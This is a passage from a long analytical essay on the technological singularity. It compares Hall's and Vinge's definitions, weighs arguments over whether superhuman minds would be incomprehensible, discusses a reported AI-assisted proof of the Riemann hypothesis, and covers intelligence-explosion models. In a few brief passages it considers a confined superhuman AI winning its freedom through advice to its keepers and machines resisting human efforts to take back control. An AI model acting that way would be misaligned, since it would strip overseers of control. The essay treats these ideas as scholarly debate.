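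Now suppose that nobody has built such a machine, but a country has gradually handed its lending, electricity supply and food distribution to several hundred separate systems. Each is somewhat better at its job than the best human specialists and can do little else. One week the electricity systems forecast a shortage and raise the night-time price for businesses. The lending systems then cut credit to bakeries, because bakeries work at night. The distribution systems predict that some bakeries will close and send the flour to other regions, and a town runs out of bread.

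Engineers may be able to reconstruct each decision afterwards and find it sensible, but no human saw the shortage coming, and nobody can predict how the systems will respond when the mayor orders emergency flour. A world where enough of life worked like this could satisfy Hall's definition, but not Vinge's 2007 version, which requires a creature superior to humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

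A strict reader might object that a system with one skill is not an intelligence "significantly greater than our own". Hall's example of a corporate system that beats managers on profit suggests a looser standard, but he also expected the systems in charge to be capable of general learning. The objection would not apply if a few hundred epihuman machines replaced the single-skill systems, and the story about the bread would stay the same.

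The sealed machine might not stay harmless for long. Vinge had argued that a confined superhuman mind could free itself by giving its keepers helpful advice. Under Hall's definition, the machine begins to control things once its keepers follow that advice, and if everyone obeys it, it has as much control as a director would. The two definitions therefore disagree mainly about the period before anyone follows the machine's advice.

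### Hall and Vinge compared

| | Vinge | Hall (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| Why prediction fails | superhuman minds exist and drive progress | superhuman minds control essential processes |
| Threshold or matter of degree | the first superhuman mind marks a threshold, but the loss of understanding can be partial | control spreads by degrees until prediction fails |
| Need for speed | expected but not required | not mentioned |
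| Could humans reverse it? | probably not, once a runaway begins | possibly, by taking processes back |

Vinge's account gives the singularity a clearer starting point, because people could in principle date the creation of the first superhuman mind. Hall calls the singularity a "point", but the control that leads to it could build up over many years, so two observers might agree on every fact about a country's machines and still disagree about whether the country had reached that point.

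Hall left speed out of his 2006 definition, and he expected a slower transition than Vinge did. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a later chapter of *Beyond AI*, he predicted that a full decade would most likely pass between the first general AIs able to teach themselves and AIs significantly more capable than humans. He thought no one person or group would control this transition.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, gave several reasons to doubt the fear, which he attributed to Vinge and Bostrom, that a machine might improve itself too fast for humans to guide it. He estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that even one of these at full capacity would only match a normal human. He added that people need about a decade to become expert in a field, and that the first versions of any AI software would be full of bugs. He also predicted that early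 human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI systems did well.

Hall also argued on economic grounds that a lone machine would not outpace everyone else. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3* (2009), he estimated that about 30,000 people were working on improving AI, so a single human-level machine would add almost nothing. It would do much better to work as an accountant and buy new hardware with its salary. Even a machine that was good at designing chips would gain by buying them, because the chip makers would be improving too. Hall concluded that an AI that tried to improve itself alone would fall steadily behind the market. If so, the likely outcome is many systems that trade with one another, which fits the plural "intelligences" in his definition.

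In *Beyond AI*, Hall called the idea of one AI gaining hegemony over the whole world by its own efforts "ludicrous". Peter (2007), reviewing the book under the same title on the Bayesian Investor blog, accepts that very fast takeoffs are improbable but thinks Hall dismisses the danger too easily. Hall had warned that AIs might differ in ability far more than humans do. Peter argues that if their abilities grew at different rates for long enough, a gap could open without any sudden leap. Human knowledge grew slowly, for example, and the Neanderthals still had little opportunity to adapt. This objection weakens Hall's forecast of a world of many traders, but his definition could apply equally well if one machine ended up in control.

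Vinge wrote in 1993 of a runaway "beyond any hope of control", but Hall's definition does not rule out humans undoing the change. If prediction fails because machines control too many processes, people could restore it by taking some of those processes back. This might be very difficult in practice. The machines might get around the attempt, as Hall expected them to get around rules. Even obedient machines could be hard to replace if, after thirty years, nobody remembered how to run the electricity grid without them. A change that people later reversed would still have been a singularity under Hall's definition, but not under Kurzweil's.

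### How many processes are "so many"?

A statistician could measure parts of Hall's definition, such as the share of loans that machines approve without human review or the share of electricity they dispatch. To combine these figures, someone would have to decide which processes are essential and how much each one counts. The set of essential processes also changes over time. In 1850, for example, few people depended on electricity.

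A simple count could mislead anyway, because people's plans usually depend on several processes at once. Suppose a family's plans for the month depend on twenty independent processes, and people can predict each correctly 99 percent of the time. The chance that all twenty go as expected is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Suppose also that when machines take over a process, people predict it correctly only 60 percent of the time.

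| Processes under machine control | Chance that all twenty go as predicted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 5 | 7% |

With these invented figures, the family can hardly plan once machines control a quarter of the processes. There is no obvious point in the decline where prediction stops working, so any threshold would be a matter of choice. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 60 percent. If machines ran all twenty processes smoothly and people could predict them 99 percent of the time, the family's plans would be no less certain than before.

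A better test would measure prediction directly. Every year, researchers could ask people to forecast ordinary events without AI help, such as next month's bread price or whether a bank will approve a given loan. If their accuracy fell sharply in the areas that superior machines controlled but held steady elsewhere, that would be good evidence for the process Hall describes. The researchers would still have to decide whether to test ordinary people or experts, and how inaccurate the forecasts would have to be to meet Hall's definition.

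Anyone applying the definition would also have to decide what "without help" means. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* (2009), Hall remarked that giving a human a pencil and paper easily produces greater-than-human intelligence, and that a computer with access to Google produces still more. Without such tools, "mere humans" are already poor at predicting much of modern life. But if they may use any tool, including an AI that can explain what the other AIs are about to do, their predictions might never fail.

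### Hall's other wordings

Hall later gave a different definition in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, where the basic idea of the singularity is that AI speeds up the creation of AI and other technology. Eventually, Hall writes, technology will change too fast for "mere mortals" to follow, let alone steer. This definition centers on speed and omits prediction and the essential processes. It describes people failing to control the pace of change, whereas the 2006 definition described machines controlling the processes people live by. Hall presents the new definition as a summary of a concept that had become better understood over the previous decade, so the difference may not show that he had changed his mind.

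His 2009 posts for the Foresight Institute depart further from the earlier definition. In part 2, he says that as someone trained in mathematics he never really liked the term "singularity", because it implies that something becomes infinite in a finite time. He reasons that intelligence makes a difference by getting things done faster and more efficiently, and proposes measuring the singularity by the growth rate of the world economy. He writes that it is best thought of as "the second half of the information technology revolution", which would extend that revolution to most physical and intellectual work. In *Singularity, part 4*, he expects most AIs to be like a secretary built into a computer or a self-driving car, and significant economic pressure from AI to begin by 2030.

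This version solves the problem of measurement, and it treats the genius in the sealed laboratory the same way as the 2006 definition. Hall says that he is not interested in local improvements with no significant effect on the total, and a machine that nobody listens to has no effect on the total. The two versions differ in other cases. An economy could grow very fast while people still ran it and could see what was coming, or machines could take over the banks and the power grid without making anyone richer. The 2009 version also includes no failure of prediction. In the same post, Hall forecasts how fast the economy will grow after the singularity and roughly when the change will come. He could predict the growth rate and still hold, without contradiction, that nobody will be able to predict particular events, but he does not say so.

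## Whether superhuman minds would differ in degree or in kind

Hall and Vinge both describe people losing the ability to predict events, but Vinge assumes more about the minds that would cause this. He used the term "strong superhumanity" for minds better than human in kind, and he suspected that people could not understand them however long they tried. If superior minds were only faster and larger, people could still work out what those minds had done, though perhaps long afterwards. Hall argued for this second view in 2007, a year after defining the singularity by a failure of prediction.

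### The goldfish argument

In a 1997 interview, which More quotes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge compared Mark Twain with a goldfish. A time traveller could bring Twain to 1997 and explain the modern world to him in a day or two. The same explanations would leave the goldfish "permanently clueless". As an argument, the comparison runs:

1. A goldfish cannot understand human affairs, however patiently somebody explains them.
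2. Superhuman minds would stand to humans as humans stand to goldfish.
3. Humans therefore could not understand the affairs of superhuman minds, however patiently somebody explained them.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. The Twain half of the comparison shows that a large gap in knowledge doesn't prevent understanding. Twain had missed more than eighty years of science but would have caught up because he could learn, whereas the goldfish can't learn such things at all. To support the second premise, Vinge needs an ability that superhuman minds would have and that humans would lack as completely as goldfish lack language. His best candidates were the abilities to copy and merge parts of oneself and to communicate at widely varying rates. These are strange, but he described them in a few sentences and his readers understood him.

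Vinge was also inconsistent about which animal to use in the comparison. When Finney and colleagues debated the singularity on the Extropians list in 1998, he wrote that the change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and added the goldfish in brackets with a smiley. The choice matters because a chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper brings food and what a locked door means. If superhuman minds were to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, humans might still understand a fair amount of what affected them.

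In a 2008 interview published after his death as *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Hans Moravec had objected to the word "singularity" in 1982. Moravec expected to become more intelligent along with the machines. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, and it would be quite clear to him what was going on. Vinge granted that his claim about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if the transition took years and people grew smarter during it. He had been less willing to concede this in the 1998 debate, where he suggested that a child could be called an enhanced embryo, but that the change is so large that the description doesn't help much. Neither answer helps people who stay as they are, the "mere humans" of Hall's definition.

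### What insects know about people

Hal Finney, a regular contributor to the list, answered a harsher version of the comparison, in which humans are to posthumans as insects are to humans. He wrote that insects probably understand nothing, so their failure to understand people means little. A fair comparison would replace understanding with something insects can do. Finney suggested that an insect's instincts amount to a rough model of the world. For example, a butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. One can then ask whether this model also works for humans, in the few terms it contains.

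Insects do quite well by this test. Butterflies keep away from large animals, which is useful because some humans try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived around humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding the thoughts behind it.

This is a good answer to the claim that people could predict nothing at all, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because Finney judges the insect's model only by how well it handles the things it represents. Keeping away from large animals protects a butterfly from a net, but not from a farmer who ploughs up the meadow. Ploughing matters far more to butterflies than nets do, yet nothing in their instincts corresponds to it. The insects that live well alongside humans also adapted over many generations, as natural selection removed those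 with unsuitable instincts. People who met a new kind of mind would have much less time to adapt.

### A threshold that humans have passed

Robin Hanson rejected the idea that minds fall on a single scale of intelligence, with each one incomprehensible to those below it. In his view, a goldfish fails to understand people because it can't think abstractly about anything, so it would understand a simpler creature no better. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Humans became general in this sense when they acquired language. Beyond that point, Hanson thought, how well one mind understands another depends mainly on how much it knows about minds in general, which people can keep learning about.

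Computers are the clearest example of such a line. Those above it, called universal computers, differ in speed and size, but each can carry out any procedure that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. With enough extra memory, a home computer from the 1980s could do every calculation that a data centre does today, although some might take longer than a human lifetime.

However, a person can carry out a procedure without understanding it. A patient clerk could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, and beat a grandmaster without knowing why any of the moves was good. If a superhuman mind is a kind of computer, the theory of computation suggests that humans could follow each step of its reasoning, but they might not understand why it takes those steps.

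Individuals also have limited memory and attention. Damien Sullivan remarked in the mailing-list debate that, from what he had heard, no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. A large group of engineers can understand one together, and Hanson relied on this kind of shared understanding when he wrote that humanity as a whole has no limit on the complexity it can handle. Vinge admitted he had no decisive reply. But humans could have passed one threshold and still have another above them, a possibility Hall took up nine years later.

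### Hall's case against and for universality

Hall borrowed the word "universality" from computing and redefined it in his paper as "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit". He asked whether such a level exists and, if so, whether humans have reached it.

Hall first distinguished universality from two things people confuse with it. One is the ability to build a mind as intelligent as one's own. Humans might build such a machine, which might build another, and so on forever, without any being better than the first. The other is speed. Hall expected that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on hardware of the same price would think a thousand times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a human lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. He conceded that it would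 be hard not to call this mind more powerful than a human one, but there could still be a limit to what it could learn.

Hall began with the case against universality. Many AI researchers used the term "bootstrap fallacy" for the belief that a machine could improve itself without bound, and Hall collected three arguments for their view.

Every intelligent animal is limited in what it can achieve. Chimpanzees learn a great deal, but they "will never create even a chimp-level AI". People also learn fastest in childhood and in fixed phases, as they do with language, and then settle into a stable understanding of the world. No human has ever undergone runaway self-improvement. Since no known mind is universal in Hall's sense, those who believe in such minds ought to show how one would work.

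Half a century of attempts to build self-improving programs had also failed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, listed self-improvement as a topic. The programs that followed either learned from experience within a narrow area or were general but gained new abilities only when somebody programmed them. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest. AM looked for interesting concepts in elementary mathematics, and Eurisko could also revise its own rules of thumb. Both made promising discoveries at first, but their progress then stalled.

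The last argument concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. Every learner needs one to generalise from examples. A strong bias makes learning fast, but it narrows the range of what can be learned and makes the learner more likely to get stuck on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall. With a weak bias, learning is too slow to be useful. If every usable learner therefore has a strong bias, no usable learner is universal.

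Hall's first argument on the other side comes from algorithmic probability, a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff invented. To predict the next symbol in a string of zeros and ones, the method takes every computer program that would produce the string so far and gives a program n bits long a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The prediction comes from comparing the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to the total weight of those that continue with a 1. With enough data, the method picks up any regularity that a program can express.

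No computer can carry the method out exactly. If one could, an engineer could build a second machine that ran the method and always printed the opposite of its prediction, and the method would then miss a perfectly regular pattern. But computers can approximate it, and Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He took this to rule out any proof that learning must stop at some fixed level. However, a real learner might not be able to find the better approximations itself, or in a reasonable time.

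Hall drew a second argument from evolution. Like AM, evolution searches for useful structures and then builds on them, and each new structure enlarges the space left to search. By the logic of the bootstrap fallacy, evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Because it didn't, Hall inferred that something keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might copy it. The inference is reasonable, but evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms, so this mechanism may be very slow.

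The argument from human uniqueness starts with the small biological differences between humans and their close relatives. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same genes, but Hall estimated that there were only about 100,000 chimpanzees in the world, roughly the number of humans born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10 percent larger than those of modern humans, but by his account their technology stayed essentially the same for 100,000 years. He thought such unequal outcomes required a difference in kind, and that a general, unlimited ability to learn would be enough to explain them.

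A small difference could also have had large effects. If one group copied skills from its neighbours slightly more faithfully than another, its knowledge could build up over the generations while the other group kept losing what it had learned. If Hall is right that a small biological change produced a new kind of mind, his argument also gives Vinge some support, because another change might do the same.

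### From one scientist to a community

The argument Hall found most convincing was based on the scientific community, which outlasts its members and makes up for their poor memories. The community has repeatedly replaced its own basic assumptions and has taught people to accept counterintuitive ideas, such as that the solid ground is moving through space. Hall saw no upper limit to what it could learn. Anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build many and have them work together as scientists do, so universality requires nothing above the human level.

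This also gave Hall an answer to the argument from bias. A single mind may keep the wrong assumptions forever, even if it thinks very fast and never dies, but a community has members with many different biases, and eventually someone's will suit the problem. His example was Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against geological orthodoxy.

Hall suspected that the average individual falls just short of universality. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and that only about 1 percent of people become scientists or engineers. A much faster machine with an IQ of 100 might therefore "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself at an accelerating rate. He concluded that a takeoff would need a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and so would come more slowly than people had imagined.

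The second condition may cause less delay than he expected, because software is easy to copy. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes OpenAI's work in September 2026 on a famous problem about fluid flow, for which the company reportedly ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel. But copies of one model will tend to share its blind spots, so even a large community of them might lack the variety of biases that Hall's argument depends on.

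Hall said the most heartening implication of the universality of human intelligence was that people could in theory learn anything any other universal learner could, "given world enough and time". The machines might be faster and have larger memories, but would differ from humans "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

This conclusion goes further than Hall's definition allows. Two minds may both improve without limit and still never learn the same things, just as somebody can count the even numbers forever without reaching an odd one. Mathematicians can prove that any universal computer can imitate any other, but Hall offers no such proof for learners. His best evidence also concerns science as a whole, so the "we" who can learn anything may be humanity rather than any one person. Hall makes a difference in degree plausible and shows that the animal analogies are weak evidence for a difference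 in kind, but he doesn't rule one out.

### Hall's scale of minds

The terms epihuman and hyperhuman belong to a longer scale in Hall's "Kinds of Minds", which follows the same idea and names each level with a Greek prefix:

| Level | Ability | Hall's description |
|---|---|---|
| Hypohuman | below human | most AI in 2007 |
| Diahuman | crossing the human range | ahead of people at some tasks, behind at others |
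| Epihuman | just above any individual | a thousand very bright people on one project |
| Hyperhuman | far above | a thousand epihuman AIs, tightly integrated |

Above the human range, Hall's scale multiplies human ability. A hyperhuman AI equals a million clever people, but it does nothing that enough people could not do together. Hall expected an epihuman AI to improve itself only about as fast as AI research was already progressing, because about a thousand people were doing the basic work in that field. A hyperhuman AI would improve itself much faster than humans could and would understand all of science as a unified whole, which no human can.

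Two further terms describe a mind's character at any level. Engineers design a "parahuman" AI around a theory of how people work, so that it gets on well with them. An "allohuman" AI has different built-in senses and motives, and might resemble Mr. Spock or an intelligent ant. Hall thought that different senses would matter little, since a universal mind could learn whatever it had not been born with, and that most of the difference would lie in motives and style of communication. A mind that is unfamiliar in these ways can be hard to predict even if it is no more intelligent than a person.

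### Learning eventually and predicting in time

Hall's view that humans can learn anything that machines can is compatible with his definition, in which "mere humans" would be unable to predict what happens next. A prediction has to be made before the event, and humans might not learn enough by then to make it.

Suppose a machine thinks like a person but a thousand times as fast. A person who wanted to follow all its reasoning would need 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months, to work through one day of its thought. If the machine acted the next morning, the person would eventually understand the action fully, but far too late. A thousand people could keep up if they found a way to divide the work, and a good summary might save most of that work. Otherwise, the person would keep falling further behind, even though no single thought is beyond human understanding.

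*Re: The Singularity*, a July 1998 message to the Extropians list, makes the same point with computer chips. An Intel 8086, a processor from 1978, might be used to break codes that a far newer chip changes every day. By the time it broke one, the result would be obsolete, "but it would still be understanding". Hall's definition therefore needs only a difference in degree, provided that the faster minds control enough of what people depend on. Vinge's strong claim, that humans could never understand superhumans, needs a difference in kind.

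### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026 an AI system produced something that no human could follow at the time, so it is possible to observe how people respond in that situation. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, and it determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

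Lean checked the proof quickly, using a small part called the kernel that tests whether each step follows from the axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another. Humans still had to make sure that the theorem at the top of the file was the Riemann hypothesis and not just something similar. The organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. A program far simpler than Claude had confirmed Claude's work, so people could rely on the result without following the reasoning, whereas goldfish can do nothing comparable with human reasoning.

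Understanding the proof took longer. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called it "exceedingly likely to be correct", as ENTER.CO reports, but said that no human understood it yet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes a footnote in which even Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

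Before the proof appeared, Litt had said that people might fail to understand such a proof either because it was badly explained or because it was too complex for anyone to get through in a lifetime, according to Head Topics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*. The second kind would be better evidence for Vinge. At seventeen million lines, the proof looked like the second kind, but most of its length had little to do with the central idea. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that the final argument needed only 6.6 percent of the code. The rest built the necessary tools, including many established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean.

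Volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8 percent. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5 percent of the original, and a more readable one of about 300,000. They had Claude expand the definitions into one long argument, simplify it across file boundaries, and repackage it. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Claude wrote all the code, and at that point no mathematician had read even the short version in full.

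By then, people were extracting the ideas from the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the core of the argument in 15 steps, as Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by a million can't be smaller than a million unless it is zero or negative. On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", a six-page note on the heart of the proof, as MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports.

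Six pages give only the main idea. Rubinstein's fuller account ran to 265 pages in its second draft and was still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and he wrote it with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The episode is therefore better evidence of what mathematicians can understand with AI as a tutor than of what they could understand alone. Even so, it fits Litt's first explanation much better than his second. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports a similar case with an earlier AI proof. OpenAI's 49-page proof of a weaker statement appeared in October, and within weeks the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he could summarise its argument in half a page.

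People did worst at foreseeing the proof. Mathematicians had long believed that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but few expected a proof so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz collects the forecasts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The forecast on the site Metaculus was 2035 just before the announcement, and had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, suggested "maybe 2050" 35 days before the proof appeared. But one man won $200 on a bet, made in December 2024, that somebody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026. He predicted the event without understanding the proof, which did not yet exist.

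Tao's prediction about the kind of proof was more accurate. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalls that he said in March that it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Rubinstein's outline links the prime numbers to elliptic curves in a way that surprised mathematicians. The details were harder to guess, even for people close to the work. Alpöge had the idea of using a long chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude suggested that, for a problem about the numbers up to X, the length of the chain should be the square root of X. Alpöge wrote that this would make his fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and then added, "And yet, what else could it be?"

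Something can thus be a shock beforehand and seem almost obvious afterwards, so failing to foresee what a mind will do is poor evidence that it differs in kind. The proof is only weak evidence about minds far beyond Claude, because such minds might produce work that nobody could condense. Mathematics is also an easy case, because a proof is written down in full and stays the same while people study it, whereas a machine that runs a food supply keeps acting. Mathematicians needed twelve days to condense 17 million lines to six pages, and in the example of the lending and electricity systems, the town ran out of bread in less time.

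## The intelligence explosion

People will have less time to understand a new kind of mind if a more capable one soon replaces it. Many writers on the singularity expect machines to design their own successors, each more quickly than the last. They took the idea from I. J. Good, a statistician at Trinity College, Oxford, who stated it in one paragraph of a paper that most of them date to 1965.

### Good's argument

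Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

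Good doesn't explain why the machine's designs should be better than the machine itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills this gap by pointing out that a machine better than people at design could design something better than anything people could design. People designed the machine, so it could design something better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

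This fails if nothing better is left to design, and it produces no explosion if the improvements shrink too quickly. Chalmers therefore adds a "proportionality thesis", the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. But Chalmers also describes a case in which a 10 percent gain leads to a gain of only 5 percent in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The machines would then keep improving for ever, but their total gain would be about 21 percent.

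Percentages like these require a scale of intelligence, and many researchers doubt that a single scale exists. Chalmers offers a version of the argument without such a scale. It requires only an ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability. Programming would qualify if good programmers can write programs that program better than they do. Other abilities would then grow to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

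Good's four steps contain no dates or speeds, so an explosion that took a thousand years would satisfy them. Later authors usually add a time limit. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Chalmers allows each stage to take decades.

### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Suppose a machine's ability doubles in two years, and each further doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. These times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, as on the curve 1/(T − t).

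If the doublings take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, the intervals also shrink toward zero, but their total has no limit. The terms 2/3 and 2/4 add up to more than a year, and so do the next four terms, the next eight and the next sixteen. Growth therefore accelerates forever without reaching infinity at any date.

| Doublings completed | Years taken, if each takes 2 years | Years taken, if each takes half as long as the last | Years taken, if they take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 … |
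|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 3.75 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.996 | 5.86 |
| 100 | 200 | just under 4 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | just under 4 | 15.0 |

Someone living through the first four doublings would have trouble telling the last two columns apart. Even in the final column, ability would have doubled about 12,000 times by year 20, reaching a number with some 3,700 digits.

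The usual general equation for such growth is

dI/dt = c·I^(1+e)

where I is intelligence, dI/dt is the rate at which it increases, c is a constant, and e measures how strongly intelligence speeds up its own growth. It is the equation Sandberg discusses for knowledge, with 1 + e in place of φ. When I doubles, the next doubling has twice as far to go, but growth is 2^(1+e) times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 1/2^e times as long as the one before. If the first takes two years, the results are:

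| e | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Date at which I becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | year 4 |
| 0.5 | 71% | year 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 93% | year 30 |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | year 290 |
| 0 | 100% | never |
| −0.1 | 107% | never |

Only a value of e above zero produces a blow-up.

No fixed value of e gives the series 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4. The series arises when the rate of growth is proportional to I·log(I), a case the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study for the research organisation Forethought. Ord (2026) shows that I then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite at every date. To test whether any kind of growth makes I infinite at a definite date, he adds up the time needed for every small gain from the starting level upward. I becomes infinite at a definite date only if the total is finite. In the equation with a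 fixed e, all growth faster than exponential has this result, and Ord thinks that this has misled people who use the equation to model AI.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff, whose method of prediction Hall used in his case for universality, calculated when a blow-up might happen. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once machines could do the work of computer scientists, people could enlarge the community by buying more machines. The larger community would make computing cheaper more quickly, so the same money would buy even more machines.

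He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start. R is the rate of spending on AI, and A is 0.1733, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. Together they give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term is much larger than the others, so this is nearly the case e = 1. For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite time, which Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If R = 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, less than five times as long as with R = 1.

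Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so the 10,000 machines needed to match the community would have cost $100 billion. In 2025 they would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, which puts the infinity point in about 2036, provided that somebody had written the software by 2025.

He expected growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, rather than a real infinity. Infinities in science, he wrote, usually indicate that the equations are breaking down, and he thought the likely weak point was the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. To convey what hundredfold growth would mean, he asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, fusion bombs, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

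### Hanson's objections and Yudkowsky's concession

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, gave a shorter version of the argument in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years of researchers' work. Once machines as capable as humans do the research, each doubling of their speed halves the time they need for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, for a total of four years.

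In the 1998 debate among Finney and colleagues, Hanson called this the closest he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth, but he disputed its central assumption that the pace of improvement depends on the amount of thinking available. If it did, the pace should have risen with the human population, which had tripled since 1930, and Hanson saw no such effect on computer hardware. He also doubted that doubling the number of hardware researchers next year would halve the doubling time. The same doubt applies to Solomonoff's second equation.

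Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage as an "introduction/illustration" of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He conceded that it did not describe a plausible situation, since nothing justified assuming endless doublings or AIs with exactly human abilities. But he thought the scenario was too pessimistic because it left out improvements in the quality of thought, and he expected a singularity between one hour and one year after the first machine with transhuman scientific ability. He later treated the growth of intelligence through "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

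Damien Sullivan observed that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next. This loop had produced exponential growth, but he saw no reason why its next stage should be explosive.

Hanson's comment on Vinge earlier that year contains two broader objections. One is that improvements get harder because people make the easy ones first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling eventually falls. For decades, better tools had made engineers more capable without accelerating Moore's law because, in Hanson's words, "their design tasks got harder".

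He also argued that a one-time gain in intelligence does not raise the rate of growth afterwards. Suppose an economy of size 100 grows by 3 percent a year, and smarter machines suddenly increase its size by half. It jumps to 150 and reaches 154.5 a year later, which is still growth of 3 percent. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one come sooner. Good's argument gives a reason to expect further gains, but not at shorter and shorter intervals.

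Benford put his doubt in mathematical terms, writing that "a simple resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular. A resistive term is a part of the equation that slows growth, and nobody may notice it at first. Take the curve that grows by 1 percent in its first year and reaches infinity in year 100, and add resistance that stops all growth at 1,000 times the starting level:

dI/dt = 0.01·I²·(1 − I/1,000)

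The resistance at first reduces growth by only a tenth of 1 percent, so I reaches 10 in year 90, almost exactly on the original schedule. It never becomes infinite, but it reaches 500 about six months after year 100. Benford is right that a small change in the equation removes the singularity. But people living at the time would still see a fiftyfold increase in about ten years, so his objection gives little reason to expect a calmer future.

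Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", and his objection bears more on speed. He wrote that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would depend on slower people and institutions. If a project takes a human nine months of thought and three months of experiments, a mind a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in under seven hours. The experiments would still take three months, so the whole project would go only about four times as fast.

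### Thorstad's case and the replies to it

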